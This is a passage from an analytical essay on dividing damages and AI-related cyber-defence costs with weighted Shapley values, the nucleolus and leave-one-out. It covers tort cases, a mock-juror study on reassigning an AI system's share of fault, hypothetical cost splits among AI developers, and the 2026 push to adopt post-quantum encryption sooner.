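The usual reply is to give the wrongdoers weights. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, traces weighted Shapley values back to Shapley's original article. The weights are set outside the game and represent differences between players that the cost function doesn't include. For successive injuries, the people responsible for each injury split the damages for it in proportion to their weights instead of equally. If the driver, the ambulance crew and the surgeon have weights of 20, 30 and 50 percent, they pay 6, 9 and 15 for the harm from the operation. The driver and the crew pay 12 and 18 for the harm from the fall. In total, the driver pays 58, the crew 27 and the surgeon 15.

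The English Court of Appeal followed the same steps in *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, fell on the bank's badly maintained forecourt. A hospital trust then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank paid her £165,953 and sought a contribution from the trust. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the harm from the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank alone responsible for the first amount and divided the second, with 25 percent to the bank and 75 percent to the trust. The bank therefore bore £81,947 and the trust £84,006. With equal weights, the bank would have borne £109,949.

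The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a guide to American law from the American Law Institute, recommends a general procedure in which a court separates the damages into parts according to who caused them, then divides each part by percentages of responsibility. Ferey and Dehez show that the result is a weighted Shapley value.

That is correct, but it is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because Ferey and Dehez also show that every division of successive injuries within their limits corresponds to some set of weights. Any judgment that charged the bank between £53,945 and £165,953 would have fitted the formula equally well. In another case, a ship's crew negligently started a fire on board, and the dock's operator made things worse by sending the ship away before the fire was out. The court charged the operator with all the extra damage. The Restatement's notes criticise this because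 there would have been no extra damage without the original fire, but the court's division is also a weighted Shapley value, with a weight of zero for the crew.

A stronger test would compare many judgments with the conditions behind the formula. Dehez and Ferey's project planned to do this with a database of French appeal decisions, according to ANR, the French national research agency.

Weighting by fault can also backfire when causes are redundant, making the camper more at fault pay less. The ordinary weighted version breaks the cost function into pieces, as we did for the three towns, and divides each piece among the campers it involves in proportion to their weights. If both fires were needed, there is a single piece of 100, and a camper with 75 percent of the fault pays 75. If either fire was enough, the pieces are a stand-alone cost of 100 for each camper and a deduction of 100 for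 the overlap. The camper with 75 percent of the fault then pays 100 minus 75 percent of the deduction, or 25. A court can correct this by reversing the weights, but it first has to know whether both fires were needed or either was enough, which it could ignore when fault didn't affect the shares.

Deciding who sets the weights is harder. In the Webb case, the weights determined the split of £112,008, about two thirds of the total. The judges explained why the trust was more to blame than the bank, but no calculation led them to 75 percent rather than 60 or 90. When two causes were both necessary, the limits allow any division, so the weights alone determine each party's share.

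Economic data can sometimes replace a judgement about fault. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* applies the Shapley value to companies that conspired to raise prices, and bases each company's responsibility on its ability to influence those prices. Even identical companies generally owe a given customer different amounts, presumably because a company has more influence over the price of its own product than over its rivals' prices. This approach works because economists can model how prices would have moved if one company had stayed out of the cartel, but there is no comparable model for how careless a surgeon was.

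### When someone cannot pay

A wrongdoer's share may be impossible to collect. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only their own share, so the victim bears the share of any defendant who is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full award from any defendant at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 loss for which the victim is 1 percent at fault, a rich defendant 1 percent and a poor one 98 percent. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect $99,000 from the rich defendant.

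If the remaining parties have to take over a missing share, there are several ways to divide it. American law usually does so in proportion to their own shares. In one case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, defendants with shares of 10 and 40 percent ended up with 20 and 80 percent. Suppose C, who left one of the small loads on the bridge, has no money:

| How C's share is reassigned | A pays | B pays |
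|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the other shares | 80 | 20 |
| Equally | 75 | 25 |
| New Shapley value, with C's load treated as part of the bridge | 50 | 50 |
| New Shapley value, as if C had left no load | 100 | 0 |

B may owe anything from nothing to half the damages, depending on how the court treats C's load, even though nobody disputes what A, B or C did. If the court counts C's load as part of the bridge, A's load or B's load alone is enough to destroy it. If the court ignores C's load, B's load is harmless.

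### Mock jurors and the AI system's share

An AI system cannot pay either, because it is not a legal person and cannot legally be at fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested what people do with the blame they would like to give it. They recruited 199 people in the United States through the survey platform Prolific and gave each two of four stories. The stories involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

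Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then learned that the AI system could not bear fault and divided all the fault among the other three. Nguyen and colleagues treated the developer and the deployer as one party because they thought companies can settle their own shares by contract. The experiment therefore did not measure how people would divide fault between a frontier lab and a company that builds on its model.

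Among the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36 percent) blamed the AI system in at least one. Participants blamed the system more often when the deployer had also contributed to the harm. They did so in about 40 percent of answers about the manuscript and 37 percent about the deleted data, compared with 16 percent for the kidnapping and 10 percent for the weight-loss plan.

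Three participants gave the same first answer about the manuscript but reassigned the AI system's 15 percent differently:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Deployer takes the whole share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Everyone's share rises in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Victim and user take more than the whole share | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

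If the deployer should take over all of the AI system's fault, as an employer does for an employee, part of that fault "leaked" to someone else in 71 of 97 answers (73 percent). It went only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. If everyone's share should instead rise in proportion, fault leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27 percent).

The lower figure is the better evidence that people shift blame away from the deployer, because the higher one includes anyone who only scaled up their first answer. Even the lower figure may be somewhat inflated, because every participant had to remove the AI system, so there was no comparison group to show how much answers change when people divide the same fault twice.

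The experiment also gives a reason to doubt precise weights. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and had been able to. When these answers made one party look worse than another, that party received at least as much fault in 84 percent of comparisons. But when the answers for two parties were identical, their shares were within 10 points of each other only 37 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent if the shares were shuffled at random. People seem much better at ranking fault than at measuring it, which makes it hard to set the weights for a weighted Shapley value.

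In a final round, participants saw how their percentages would change what the victim received. Some learned of rules with a sharp threshold, such as one that makes a deployer liable for the whole award once its share of the fault reaches 51 percent. Only 10 of 258 answers under such rules crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant raised the deployer's share from 10 percent to exactly 51, and justified this by assuming that the deployer had promised to keep the manuscript safe, which the story did not mention. Another lowered a victim's share from 50 to 49 percent, just enough to preserve the victim's compensation, and gave much the same reasons as before.

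Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI carelessly. The victim could then collect from the deployer even if jurors had shifted the AI system's fault to a user who could not pay. They argue that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault by the deployer to help the victim. They estimate that this rule would increase findings in the victim's favour by 0.6 percentage points, but the uncertainty runs from a decrease of 6.4 points to an increase of 7.5, so a modest effect remains possible. The study's participants also did not deliberate together, as real jurors do.

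The proposal would not help victims who were themselves assigned the AI system's share, which happened in 24 percent of the answers that blamed the system. A deployer that paid the full award would also have to recover the other parties' shares from them. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions instead divides fault in discrimination cases among developers and deployers by their relative fault, so someone still has to choose the percentages.

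## A hypothetical cyber-defence bill shared among AI firms

Courts divide damages after a victim is harmed, but much of the cost of defence comes before any harm, for example when a hospital replaces old software because attackers could use AI to break into it. No published scheme appears to divide such costs among AI companies by the Shapley value, the nucleolus or any similar formula.

The two examples below show what such a scheme might look like. The figures, in millions of pounds a year, are invented round numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates of what any company costs the public.

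### Proposals for sharing responsibility

People who want AI companies to pay rarely say how the companies should split the bill. In *Big Tech’s Protection Racket*, the British politicians Davey and Collins (2026) want governments to make large technology firms bear the cost of replacing encryption. They name eight firms but don't say what each would owe. Martin (2026), in *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*, criticises frontier labs for asking governments and the security industry to sort out the consequences of their products, and calls on the labs to propose a realistic framework of legal accountability for AI agents. In the United States, the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. But according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, few precedents settle whether the developer or the deployer pays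 when an AI agent does harm.

The closest thing to a formula comes from Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*. It applies to a single harmful event involving an AI agent built from several companies' products:

causal contribution of a party = probability of the harm, given what happened − probability of the harm without that party's relevant decisions.

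Parties share responsibility in proportion to their contributions, but only if they could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The rest falls on institutions that failed to close the gap when they could have, for example through standards or monitoring.

This is leave-one-out with a test of foresight, so it shares that method's problem with redundant causes. If either of two open models would have been enough for an attack, removing one changes nothing, so both releasers have a contribution of zero. If nobody else contributed, the institutions carry all the responsibility, which for a public bill would presumably mean that taxpayers pay. Hu and colleagues call the contribution a theoretical anchor rather than something directly observable. In their worked example, about an agent browsing the web, they identify which companies fell short but give no percentages.

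Computer scientists also use the Shapley value to share responsibility among agents in formal models, as *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) does something similar for teams of language models. The players in that work are parts of one system rather than companies sharing a bill.

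*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) would grade each company's liability by how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. It accepts that "who owes what share when many hands build one system" is still an open problem, and suggests three American models. The Superfund law makes companies that contributed to a polluted site liable for its clean-up, a tax on every vaccine dose funds compensation for vaccine injuries, and nuclear operators pay into a common insurance fund.

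None of these requires working out what each coalition of companies would have cost. According to Hilbert, about 60 percent of the vaccine fund's awards are settlements that don't determine whether a vaccine caused the harm. An AI version might tax each use of a model, but a developer that releases its model openly can't count how often people use the copies they download.

### A runway of capability

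Suppose that four developers have one model each. Defending the country against misuse of developer 1's model alone would cost 20, and the figures for developers 2, 3 and 4 are 50, 60 and 100. Developer 2 is an open releaser and developer 4 is a frontier lab. If the defences needed for one model also protect against every model with a lower figure, this is an airport game, with levels of defence instead of stretches of runway:

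| Level of defence | Added cost | Developers whose models require it | Charge to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 5 |
| Second | 30 | 2, 3 and 4 | 10 |
| Third | 10 | 3 and 4 | 5 |
| Fourth | 40 | 4 | 40 |

The Shapley value charges the four developers 5, 15, 20 and 60. The nucleolus charges them 10, 16.7, 16.7 and 56.7. Both divisions are in the core, and under both the lab pays the whole 40 for the last level. Developer 1's charge differs most in proportional terms, doubling under the nucleolus.

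The lab's charge of 60, though it looks high, gives the lab a good reason to be careful. If the lab limited its model to the capability of developer 3's, the country would save 40, and the lab's Shapley charge would fall by exactly 40, to 20. The lab could still object that a more capable model isn't necessarily more dangerous. It can suspend a customer's account, whereas developer 2 can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

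That objection is about the figures. If control over access makes the lab's model safer, its figure should be lower than 100. But if an open model needs different kinds of defence from a closed one, a single scale can't represent that. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that policymakers consider how companies release AI systems when deciding who is responsible for harms. The runway analogy can include that information only by raising or lowering a figure.

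### When an open releaser catches up

Now suppose that developer 2 publishes a new model that also calls for defences costing 100. The country has already paid for those defences because of the lab, so the bill stays the same, but the shares change:

| Developer | Shapley value before | Shapley value after | Nucleolus before | Nucleolus after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 (open releaser) | 15 | 38.3 | 16.7 | 32.5 |
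| 3 | 20 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 25 |
| 4 (frontier lab) | 60 | 38.3 | 56.7 | 32.5 |

The nucleolus seems the worse rule here because it raises developer 3's charge by half, the same defect it showed in the runway example. Under the Shapley value, developer 3 pays slightly less because three developers, rather than two, now share the cost of the third level.

It is harder to say whether the releaser should pay 23.3 more. The argument for the increase is that the releaser and the lab now each make the same defences necessary. The country would still need all of them if the lab shut down, so it would be odd to keep charging the lab as if it alone created the need.

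The case against charging the releaser is that the release cost the public nothing. The releaser may even have waited until the defences were in place, as a responsible developer would. If publishing the new model were worth 20 to the releaser, a charge of 23.3 would stop the release even though it adds nothing to the bill.

The charge also affects the lab's decisions. Moving from 60 to 100 costs the lab 40 a year while it is alone at the frontier. Once the releaser catches up, the lab pays only 20 a year more than it would if it had stayed at 60. A lab that expects rivals to copy its advances within months can therefore expect to pay much less than 40 a year for being the first to make the defences necessary.

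### Four companies and four defences

The second example divides the bill by routes to harm. It has an open releaser (O), a host (H), a frontier lab (L) and a deployer (D) that builds products on the lab's model. Four kinds of defence cost 100 in total:

| Defence | Cost | Needed if these are present | O | H | L | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic hardening of computer systems | 30 | O, or L and D together | 20 | – | 5 | 5 |
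| Policing of hosted copies | 20 | O and H | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| Detection of abuse of the deployer's products | 30 | L and D | – | – | 15 | 15 |
| Protection against frontier-only threats | 20 | L | – | – | 20 | – |
| Shapley value | 100 | | 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 |

Only the cost of the hardening takes any work to divide. Attackers can get a capable model from the open releaser, or they can use a product that the lab and the deployer provide together. The releaser pays for the hardening unless it arrives last, so it pays in two thirds of all orders. The lab pays only if it arrives after the deployer and before the releaser, and the deployer pays only if it arrives after the lab and before the releaser. Each of these happens in a sixth of all orders. The shares are the same as for the three loads on the bridge.

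Leave-one-out charges the four companies 20, 20, 50 and 30. The charges total 120 even though nobody pays for the hardening, which would still be necessary without any one company because a route would remain open. The releaser and the host each pay the full 20 for policing, and the lab and the deployer each pay the full 30 for detecting abuse.

### A second open release

Suppose that another developer publishes an identical model and the host stores that too. The bill is still 100.

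| Company | Shapley value, one release | Shapley value, two releases | Leave-one-out, one release | Leave-one-out, two releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First releaser | 30 | 15.8 | 20 | 0 |
| Second releaser | – | 15.8 | – | 0 |
| Host | 10 | 13.3 | 20 | 20 |
| Frontier lab | 40 | 37.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Deployer | 20 | 17.5 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 120 | 100 |

Leave-one-out now covers the bill exactly, but this is not a reason to prefer it. It charges for abuse detection twice and does not charge for the hardening, and with these figures the two errors cancel.

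If either releaser withdrew its model alone, the country would save nothing, but if both withdrew, it would save 20. Leave-one-out therefore charges each releaser nothing, which is correct for its own decision but ignores the 20 that the two releases cost together. A developer that expects others to publish an equivalent model would expect to pay nothing, no matter how many developers reason the same way.

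The Shapley value avoids this, but it distorts individual decisions about whether to release a model. With no open release, the bill would be 80, with the lab paying 50 and the deployer 30. The first release adds 20 to the bill, but its developer pays 30. A developer that valued publishing at 25 would therefore hold back, even though the benefit exceeds the added cost of 20. The second release adds nothing to the bill, but its developer pays 15.8. Neither charge reflects what researchers, small businesses and security teams gain from an open model, so both may discourage releases that would benefit society as a whole.

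Other companies also gain or lose from a decision they did not make. The first release saves the lab and the deployer 10 each, and the second saves the first releaser 14.2. A developer facing a large bill would therefore benefit if a rival published the same thing.

AI companies, unlike the imaginary towns, arrive in a real order, so one could skip the averaging and charge each company what it added to the bill when its product came out. Each would then pay exactly the cost of its own decision. If the lab came first, followed by the deployer, the releaser and the host, they would pay 20, 60, 0 and 20.

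But the deployer would pay 60 for completing a route that the lab had half built, and the releaser would pay nothing for a model that would have cost it 30 if it had come out first. Developers would also have a reason to wait for someone else to go first. Averaging over all orders is a defensible way to remove the luck of timing, but it weakens incentives.

### Why the core is empty

The releaser's stand-alone cost is 30, because its model alone would require the hardening. The lab's is 20, the cost of defending against the frontier-only threats. The host and the deployer have stand-alone costs of zero, since a host with nothing to store and a deployer with no model to build on endanger nobody. The core is empty because the four companies would cover at most 50 of the 100 if none paid more than its stand-alone cost.

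The missing 50 is the cost of policing hosted copies and detecting abuse. Each of these defences is needed only because two companies are present, so neither company would have caused its cost alone. A shortfall like this arises whenever a harm needs several contributors, unless savings elsewhere in the bill offset it.

Ferey and Dehez solved this problem for successive injuries by reversing the condition, so that every group pays at least what it would have caused alone. The reversed condition can't be met here. The releaser and the host alone would cause costs of 50, and the lab and the deployer alone would cause costs of 80, so together they would have to pay at least 130. That is 30 more than the total bill, because either pair would have made the hardening necessary and its cost is counted twice. These redundant causes rule out the reversed core, just as the joint causes rule out the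 ordinary one.

An empty core doesn't threaten a compulsory charge. *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (2025), which is about allocating financial risk, gives the usual reason for worrying about one: players who are charged too much leave and look for a better coalition. Malmö could have left by building its own waterworks, but a frontier lab can't move to a society in which its own model is the only source of danger. It could stop selling its model in a country, but attackers might still reach the model from abroad, and the country would still need the defences. An empty core does mean that any division of the full bill will charge some company or group of companies more than it would cost to defend against their models alone, and they can take that complaint to courts and legislatures.

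The nucleolus still exists, and charges the releaser 40, the host 10, the lab 35 and the deployer 15. Under the Shapley value, the host and the deployer together pay 30 more than their stand-alone cost, and so do the host and the lab. The nucleolus reduces both excesses to 25 by charging the releaser 10 more. It is hard to see why the releaser should pay more to reduce a joint complaint from a host and a deployer that have no dealings with each other.

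### The open releaser's share

The releaser has a better complaint about the hardening. Attackers can get a capable model by two routes, and only one is the open route, yet the releaser pays 20 of the 30. It pays so much because the other route needs both the lab and the deployer, each of which is harmless without the other. If the lab were its own deployer, as OpenAI is, the releaser would pay 15 for the hardening instead of 20, and its total would fall from 30 to 25. The merged company would pay 65, compared with the 60 that the lab and the deployer pay as separate companies. An open releaser's bill should not depend on how its competitors organise their business, so there is a good case for first counting each route as one player and then dividing its share among the companies involved.

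The releaser, however, has given up powers that the lab keeps. It can't update downloaded copies, restore safeguards that users have removed, or cut off an attacker. Reed and colleagues would allocate regulatory responsibility by contribution, knowledge, control and the capacity to prevent harm. Under that approach, the releaser's current lack of control reduces its responsibility, but its decision to give up control surely adds to it.

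Hilbert is more lenient and suggests that if a developer publishes an open model with adequate warnings, some of the responsibility could move to those who deploy and use it, so that liability doesn't stifle innovation. That may be reasonable when a hospital ignores a warning, but it works badly for a defence bill, because the users who make defences necessary are criminals, who won't pay a share whether or not they were warned.

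### The host's complaint

The host trained no models, earns little from any single model in this example, and would cost the public nothing by itself. When a second developer published an identical model, the host's charge rose from 10 to 13.3, even though the policing still cost 20. With ten identical releases, the host would pay 18.2 and each releaser about 3.1.

The Shapley value treats the host this way because each releaser has become replaceable and the host has not. Taking down one of the ten models saves nothing, while closing the host saves the whole 20. That is a sound reason to put pressure on the host, but a weak one for saying it has become more to blame. The result also assumes that the models could not be hosted elsewhere. With one releaser and two identical hosts, each host would pay only 3.3 and the releaser would pay 33.3.

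*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that whoever controls a layer of an AI system, from computing hardware to records of what the system did, should be liable for failures in that layer. The host might prefer this rule because it didn't make the model's weights and could argue that the danger lies in them. But the host controls which files it stores, who can download those files and how quickly it responds to warnings, so it could owe all 20 under the same rule if the failure is a dangerous copy left online for months.

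Companies tend to describe their own layer narrowly. Cen and colleagues cite interviews in which engineers took responsibility only for the components under their direct control, which can leave nobody responsible for harms elsewhere in the chain. With one releaser and one host, the Shapley value splits the 20 equally between them, which at least avoids having to decide which layer failed.

The host is much worse off if the releaser is a foreign company that refuses to pay. One option is to raise the other charges in proportion, so that the host pays 14.3, the lab 57.1 and the deployer 28.6. Another is to treat the foreign model as given. The public then pays the 30 for hardening, since the country would need it whatever the other companies did. The host pays all 20 for policing, the lab pays 35 and the deployer 15. The second option is fairer to the lab and the deployer, but it doubles the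 host's charge because another company refused to pay.

### The frontier lab and the deployer

Some people would reject the lab's charge of 40 altogether. InternetUA's Ukrainian-language report *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (2026) describes a discussion at the Reuters NEXT conference about who should pay for attacks that AI makes cheaper. The chief executive of Kraft Heinz wanted model developers to bear more responsibility. A Google representative compared the question to asking whether computer makers are responsible for crimes committed with their machines.

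The comparison exposes a weakness in the method. If the example also included a computer maker, without whose machines none of the four defences would be necessary, the Shapley value would charge it 44.2, more than anyone else, and the lab's share would fall to 22.5. Hardly anyone would think that fair. The calculation can't exclude the computer maker, because it depends only on whose presence changes the cost. Somebody has to decide beforehand that selling computers is innocent and selling access to a powerful model is not.

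There are reasons to treat labs and computer makers differently. A lab can test what its model can do, refuse certain requests and watch for patterns of abuse, while a computer maker has almost no such control. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that no company can fully remove. The American doctrine on ultrahazardous activities imposes strict liability, so a lab couldn't escape the charge by showing that its safeguards were good. This fits the Shapley value, which also doesn't depend on fault.

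Labs may also deserve credit for helping with defence. According to InternetUA, the search company Perplexity said it had used AI-based security tools to fight off an autonomous AI attacker. Suppose the lab's model lowers the cost of hardening by 12 whenever the lab is present and hardening is needed. The bill falls to 88, and the charges become O 28, H 10, L 32 and D 18. The lab gets two thirds of the saving. Someone would have to check that the tools reduced public spending, since every lab would claim they did.

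The lab and the deployer also have to share the 30 for detecting abuse. The Shapley value splits it equally, although they know different things. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' limitations but not how others will use them, while deployers adapt the models to the settings where harm occurs and are often smaller and less technically capable. An equal split also weakens both companies' incentives to reduce the cost. If the lab could spend 10 on a safeguard that cut the cost of detection from 30 to 15, it would save only 7.5 and might not bother. The deployer would save the other 7.5, so the two could agree to share the expense of the safeguard. Such an agreement is easier for companies with a contract than for a releaser and the strangers who download its model.

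Charging only one of them would create a different problem. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who uses an AI system that sometimes gives false answers. If the expert is liable for harm to a client, they have the right incentive to check the answers, but the developer has no reason to invest in accuracy. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the expert's choices are distorted. Making the expert liable is better only if it leads to checking that matters enough. Once the technology is accurate enough that checking is unnecessary, the developer should be liable.

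That model is about honest mistakes, so little of it applies to criminals who deliberately misuse a product. But its conclusion that the best division can change as the technology improves probably still applies. A split between lab and deployer that suits today's products may need revising when the lab's safeguards catch most abuse.

Price changes may also make what each firm ultimately pays differ from its official share. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a handful of companies dominate the most advanced models, and moving an application from one model to another can be expensive. A lab in that position could pass much of its 40 on to deployers by raising its prices, but an open releaser that gives its model away could not.

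### Equal shares and shares of revenue

A government might decide that all this is too complicated and charge the four companies equally or by revenue. Suppose that the releaser earns 5 percent of their combined revenue, the host 10, the lab 60 and the deployer 25:

| Rule | O | H | L | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Nucleolus | 40 | 10 | 35 | 15 | 100 |
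| Leave-one-out | 20 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 120 |
| Equal shares | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Shares of revenue | 5 | 10 | 60 | 25 | 100 |

Equal shares are hard to defend for the host, which would pay 25 even though it never adds more than 20 to the cost of any coalition. They also invite arguments about which firms should have to contribute, because a small start-up would pay as much as a frontier lab.

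Revenue is a stronger candidate. Tax authorities already collect the figures, and the companies that can best afford to pay would pay the most. The host's and the deployer's charges are also close to their Shapley values, but only because of the revenues in this example. The main objection is that the releaser pays 5 for a model that would have required defences costing 30 even if no other company existed. People who regard open models as a public good may welcome that as a subsidy, but others will object that the lab's customers are paying for risks a competitor created.

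Both simple rules do have one advantage for incentives. Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation*, study supply chains in which one cancelled contract leads to another. To illustrate their argument, suppose a supplier has to break one of two contracts. Breaking the first costs the customer 11 and causes no further cancellations. Breaking the second costs the customer only 10, but causes nine more cancellations that cost 10 each. A supplier that pays only for the direct loss will break the second contract and cause total losses of 100.

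If every company instead pays a fixed fraction of the total loss, they all want the total to be as small as possible. Gudmundsson and colleagues prove that only rules with fixed fractions meet their four conditions, one of which is that companies always choose the cheapest path. Equal division is one such rule, but Gudmundsson and colleagues prefer fractions based on how many of the possible chains each company belongs to. These fractions are the Shapley value of a related game.

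The companies in that model care only about their liability, however, and gain nothing else from choosing one path over another. AI companies publish models because they expect to benefit. The table below compares how much a company would save by avoiding a cost of 20. It assumes that the releaser stays on the list of payers and that revenues don't change:

| Rule | Releaser decides not to publish | Lab removes the frontier-only threats |
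|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 30 | 20 |
| Equal shares | 5 | 5 |
| Shares of revenue | 1 | 12 |

A releaser that would pay only 1 of the 20 it adds to the bill will hardly consider the bill. Under the Shapley value, the releaser would pay one and a half times what it adds. That error would matter more if the charge stopped valuable releases. But it is smaller than the errors under the two simple rules, and there is no error under the Shapley value for the lab's decision.

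A real bill would also include spending that no AI company caused. When the British government announced its £130 million for AI cyber defence, a minister said that the country could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas", according to Stan. If part of the money is meant to build up British suppliers, the companies could fairly ask to exclude that part before the rest is divided.

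## Faster replacement of encryption: an AI defence cost of 2026

In December 2026, American officials asked organisations to replace their encryption sooner than planned. The replacement was due anyway because of quantum computers, but discoveries by AI labs gave officials a new reason to hurry.

Much of the internet depends on public-key cryptography, which lets computers set up a private connection over a network that anyone can watch. A large enough quantum computer could break the methods now in common use, although no such machine is known to exist. Post-quantum cryptography replaces these methods with ones designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

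### Published and unpublished findings

On 30 November, Anthropic published results that an unreleased AI model had found about lattices, the mathematical structures behind new post-quantum standards. The results concern the replacement encryption rather than the encryption most systems use today. Anthropic said they have no practical consequences for current security but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Independent cryptographers also judged the attack impractical (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

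Other findings remain unpublished. On 2 December, the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, and two other US cybersecurity offices wrote in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography in use. The three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted faster upgrades. The same day, the NSA told the owners of classified and military networks to speed up their switch to new encryption immediately. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed a faster switch.

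On 3 December, the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but it urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that this assessment seems to cover only the published lattice work. He adds that NIST plans to bring forward the dates for retiring older methods.

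On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them to the government. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

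Anyone dividing the cost should therefore treat the two sets of findings separately. The unpublished weaknesses are a direct reason to leave the old encryption sooner. Some industry experts drew the same lesson from the lattice results, according to *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* (Dille and DiMolfetta, 2026). But the lattice results are a weaker reason, because doubts about the new methods are not in themselves grounds for adopting them faster. If those results force a second replacement, that will be a separate cost with a different set of players.

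### What the switch would have cost anyway

The White House budget office gave a rough estimate of about $7.1 billion, in 2024 prices, for switching the federal government's priority systems to post-quantum cryptography between 2025 and 2035 (OMB, *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2024). A significant part of this is for replacing systems that cannot run the new methods. The estimate excludes national security systems, state governments and private companies, so it covers only a fraction of what the whole country will spend.

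The timetable had already changed once before December. On 22 June, the White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) set deadlines for the most important civilian federal systems. By the end of 2030, agencies must replace the methods that set up secret keys, and by the end of 2031, those that produce digital signatures. The order's stated reason is quantum computers, and it does not mention AI. HSToday's *OMB Issues Federal Roadmap for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* describes the wider schedule, which has five phases and runs to 2035.

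AI companies share only the extra cost of replacing encryption sooner. If the switch would have cost 100 on the June timetable and costs 130 on the new one, the amount to share is 30. Dividing all 130 would also make the companies pay for defending against quantum computers.

Part of the extra cost comes from spending earlier. According to MeriTalk, the budget office told agencies in June to build the switch into their normal hardware replacement cycles. An agency that planned to buy servers for 100 at the end of 2030 may now have to buy them at the end of 2027. At 5 percent interest, 86.4 set aside in 2027 would have grown to 100 by 2030, so buying early costs an extra 13.6 even if the price stays the same.

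Mistakes can also raise the cost. Soghoian expects a rushed switch to cost far more than a planned one and to knock some important systems offline. He blames some of the rush on panic, because officials named no algorithms and left the public to guess. If he is right, the labs alone did not cause the full 30. Suppose that either lab's findings would have cost 20 if announced calmly, and that the confusion added 10. With the government as a third player, the government's Shapley value is 6.7 and each lab's is 11.7.

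Faster replacement can also save money. Matishak and Martin report an NSA warning that organisations that keep buying equipment without the new protection may later have to replace it at great expense. The calculation should include those savings and the benefit of earlier protection against quantum computers. NIST cited advances in both AI and quantum computing as reasons for urgency. If progress in quantum computing alone would have raised the cost from 100 to 110, the baseline should be 110, which leaves only 20 to share.

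No official estimate of the extra cost appears to exist, and even the baseline is poorly known. The 2024 estimate assumed a slower timetable than the one in force by June 2026. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that none of 24 federal agencies had fully carried out the recommended preparations, partly because they lacked processes for estimating how much money they needed. An agency that did not know what the planned switch would cost can hardly estimate how much the faster timetable adds. GAO finished a restricted version of the audit in September 2025, so some agencies may have improved since then.

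### Two labs and one extra cost

Suppose that two labs each found enough to force the country to replace its encryption faster, at an extra cost of 30. The labs are redundant causes, like the two large campfires. If either had found nothing, the other's findings would still have forced the faster replacement, so leave-one-out charges neither lab. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the labs could arrive. In each order the first lab adds 30 and the second adds nothing, so each pays 15.

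That is only one possibility. The table shows how the charges change with what each lab's findings would have required by themselves:

| How the findings relate | Extra cost, lab 1 alone | Extra cost, lab 2 alone | Leave-one-out charges | Shapley charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each forces the whole hurry | 30 | 30 | 0 and 0 | 15 and 15 |
| Lab 2's findings force part of what lab 1's force | 30 | 12 | 18 and 0 | 24 and 6 |
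| They affect different systems | 18 | 12 | 18 and 12 | 18 and 12 |
| Only both together justify hurrying | 0 | 0 | 30 and 30 | 15 and 15 |

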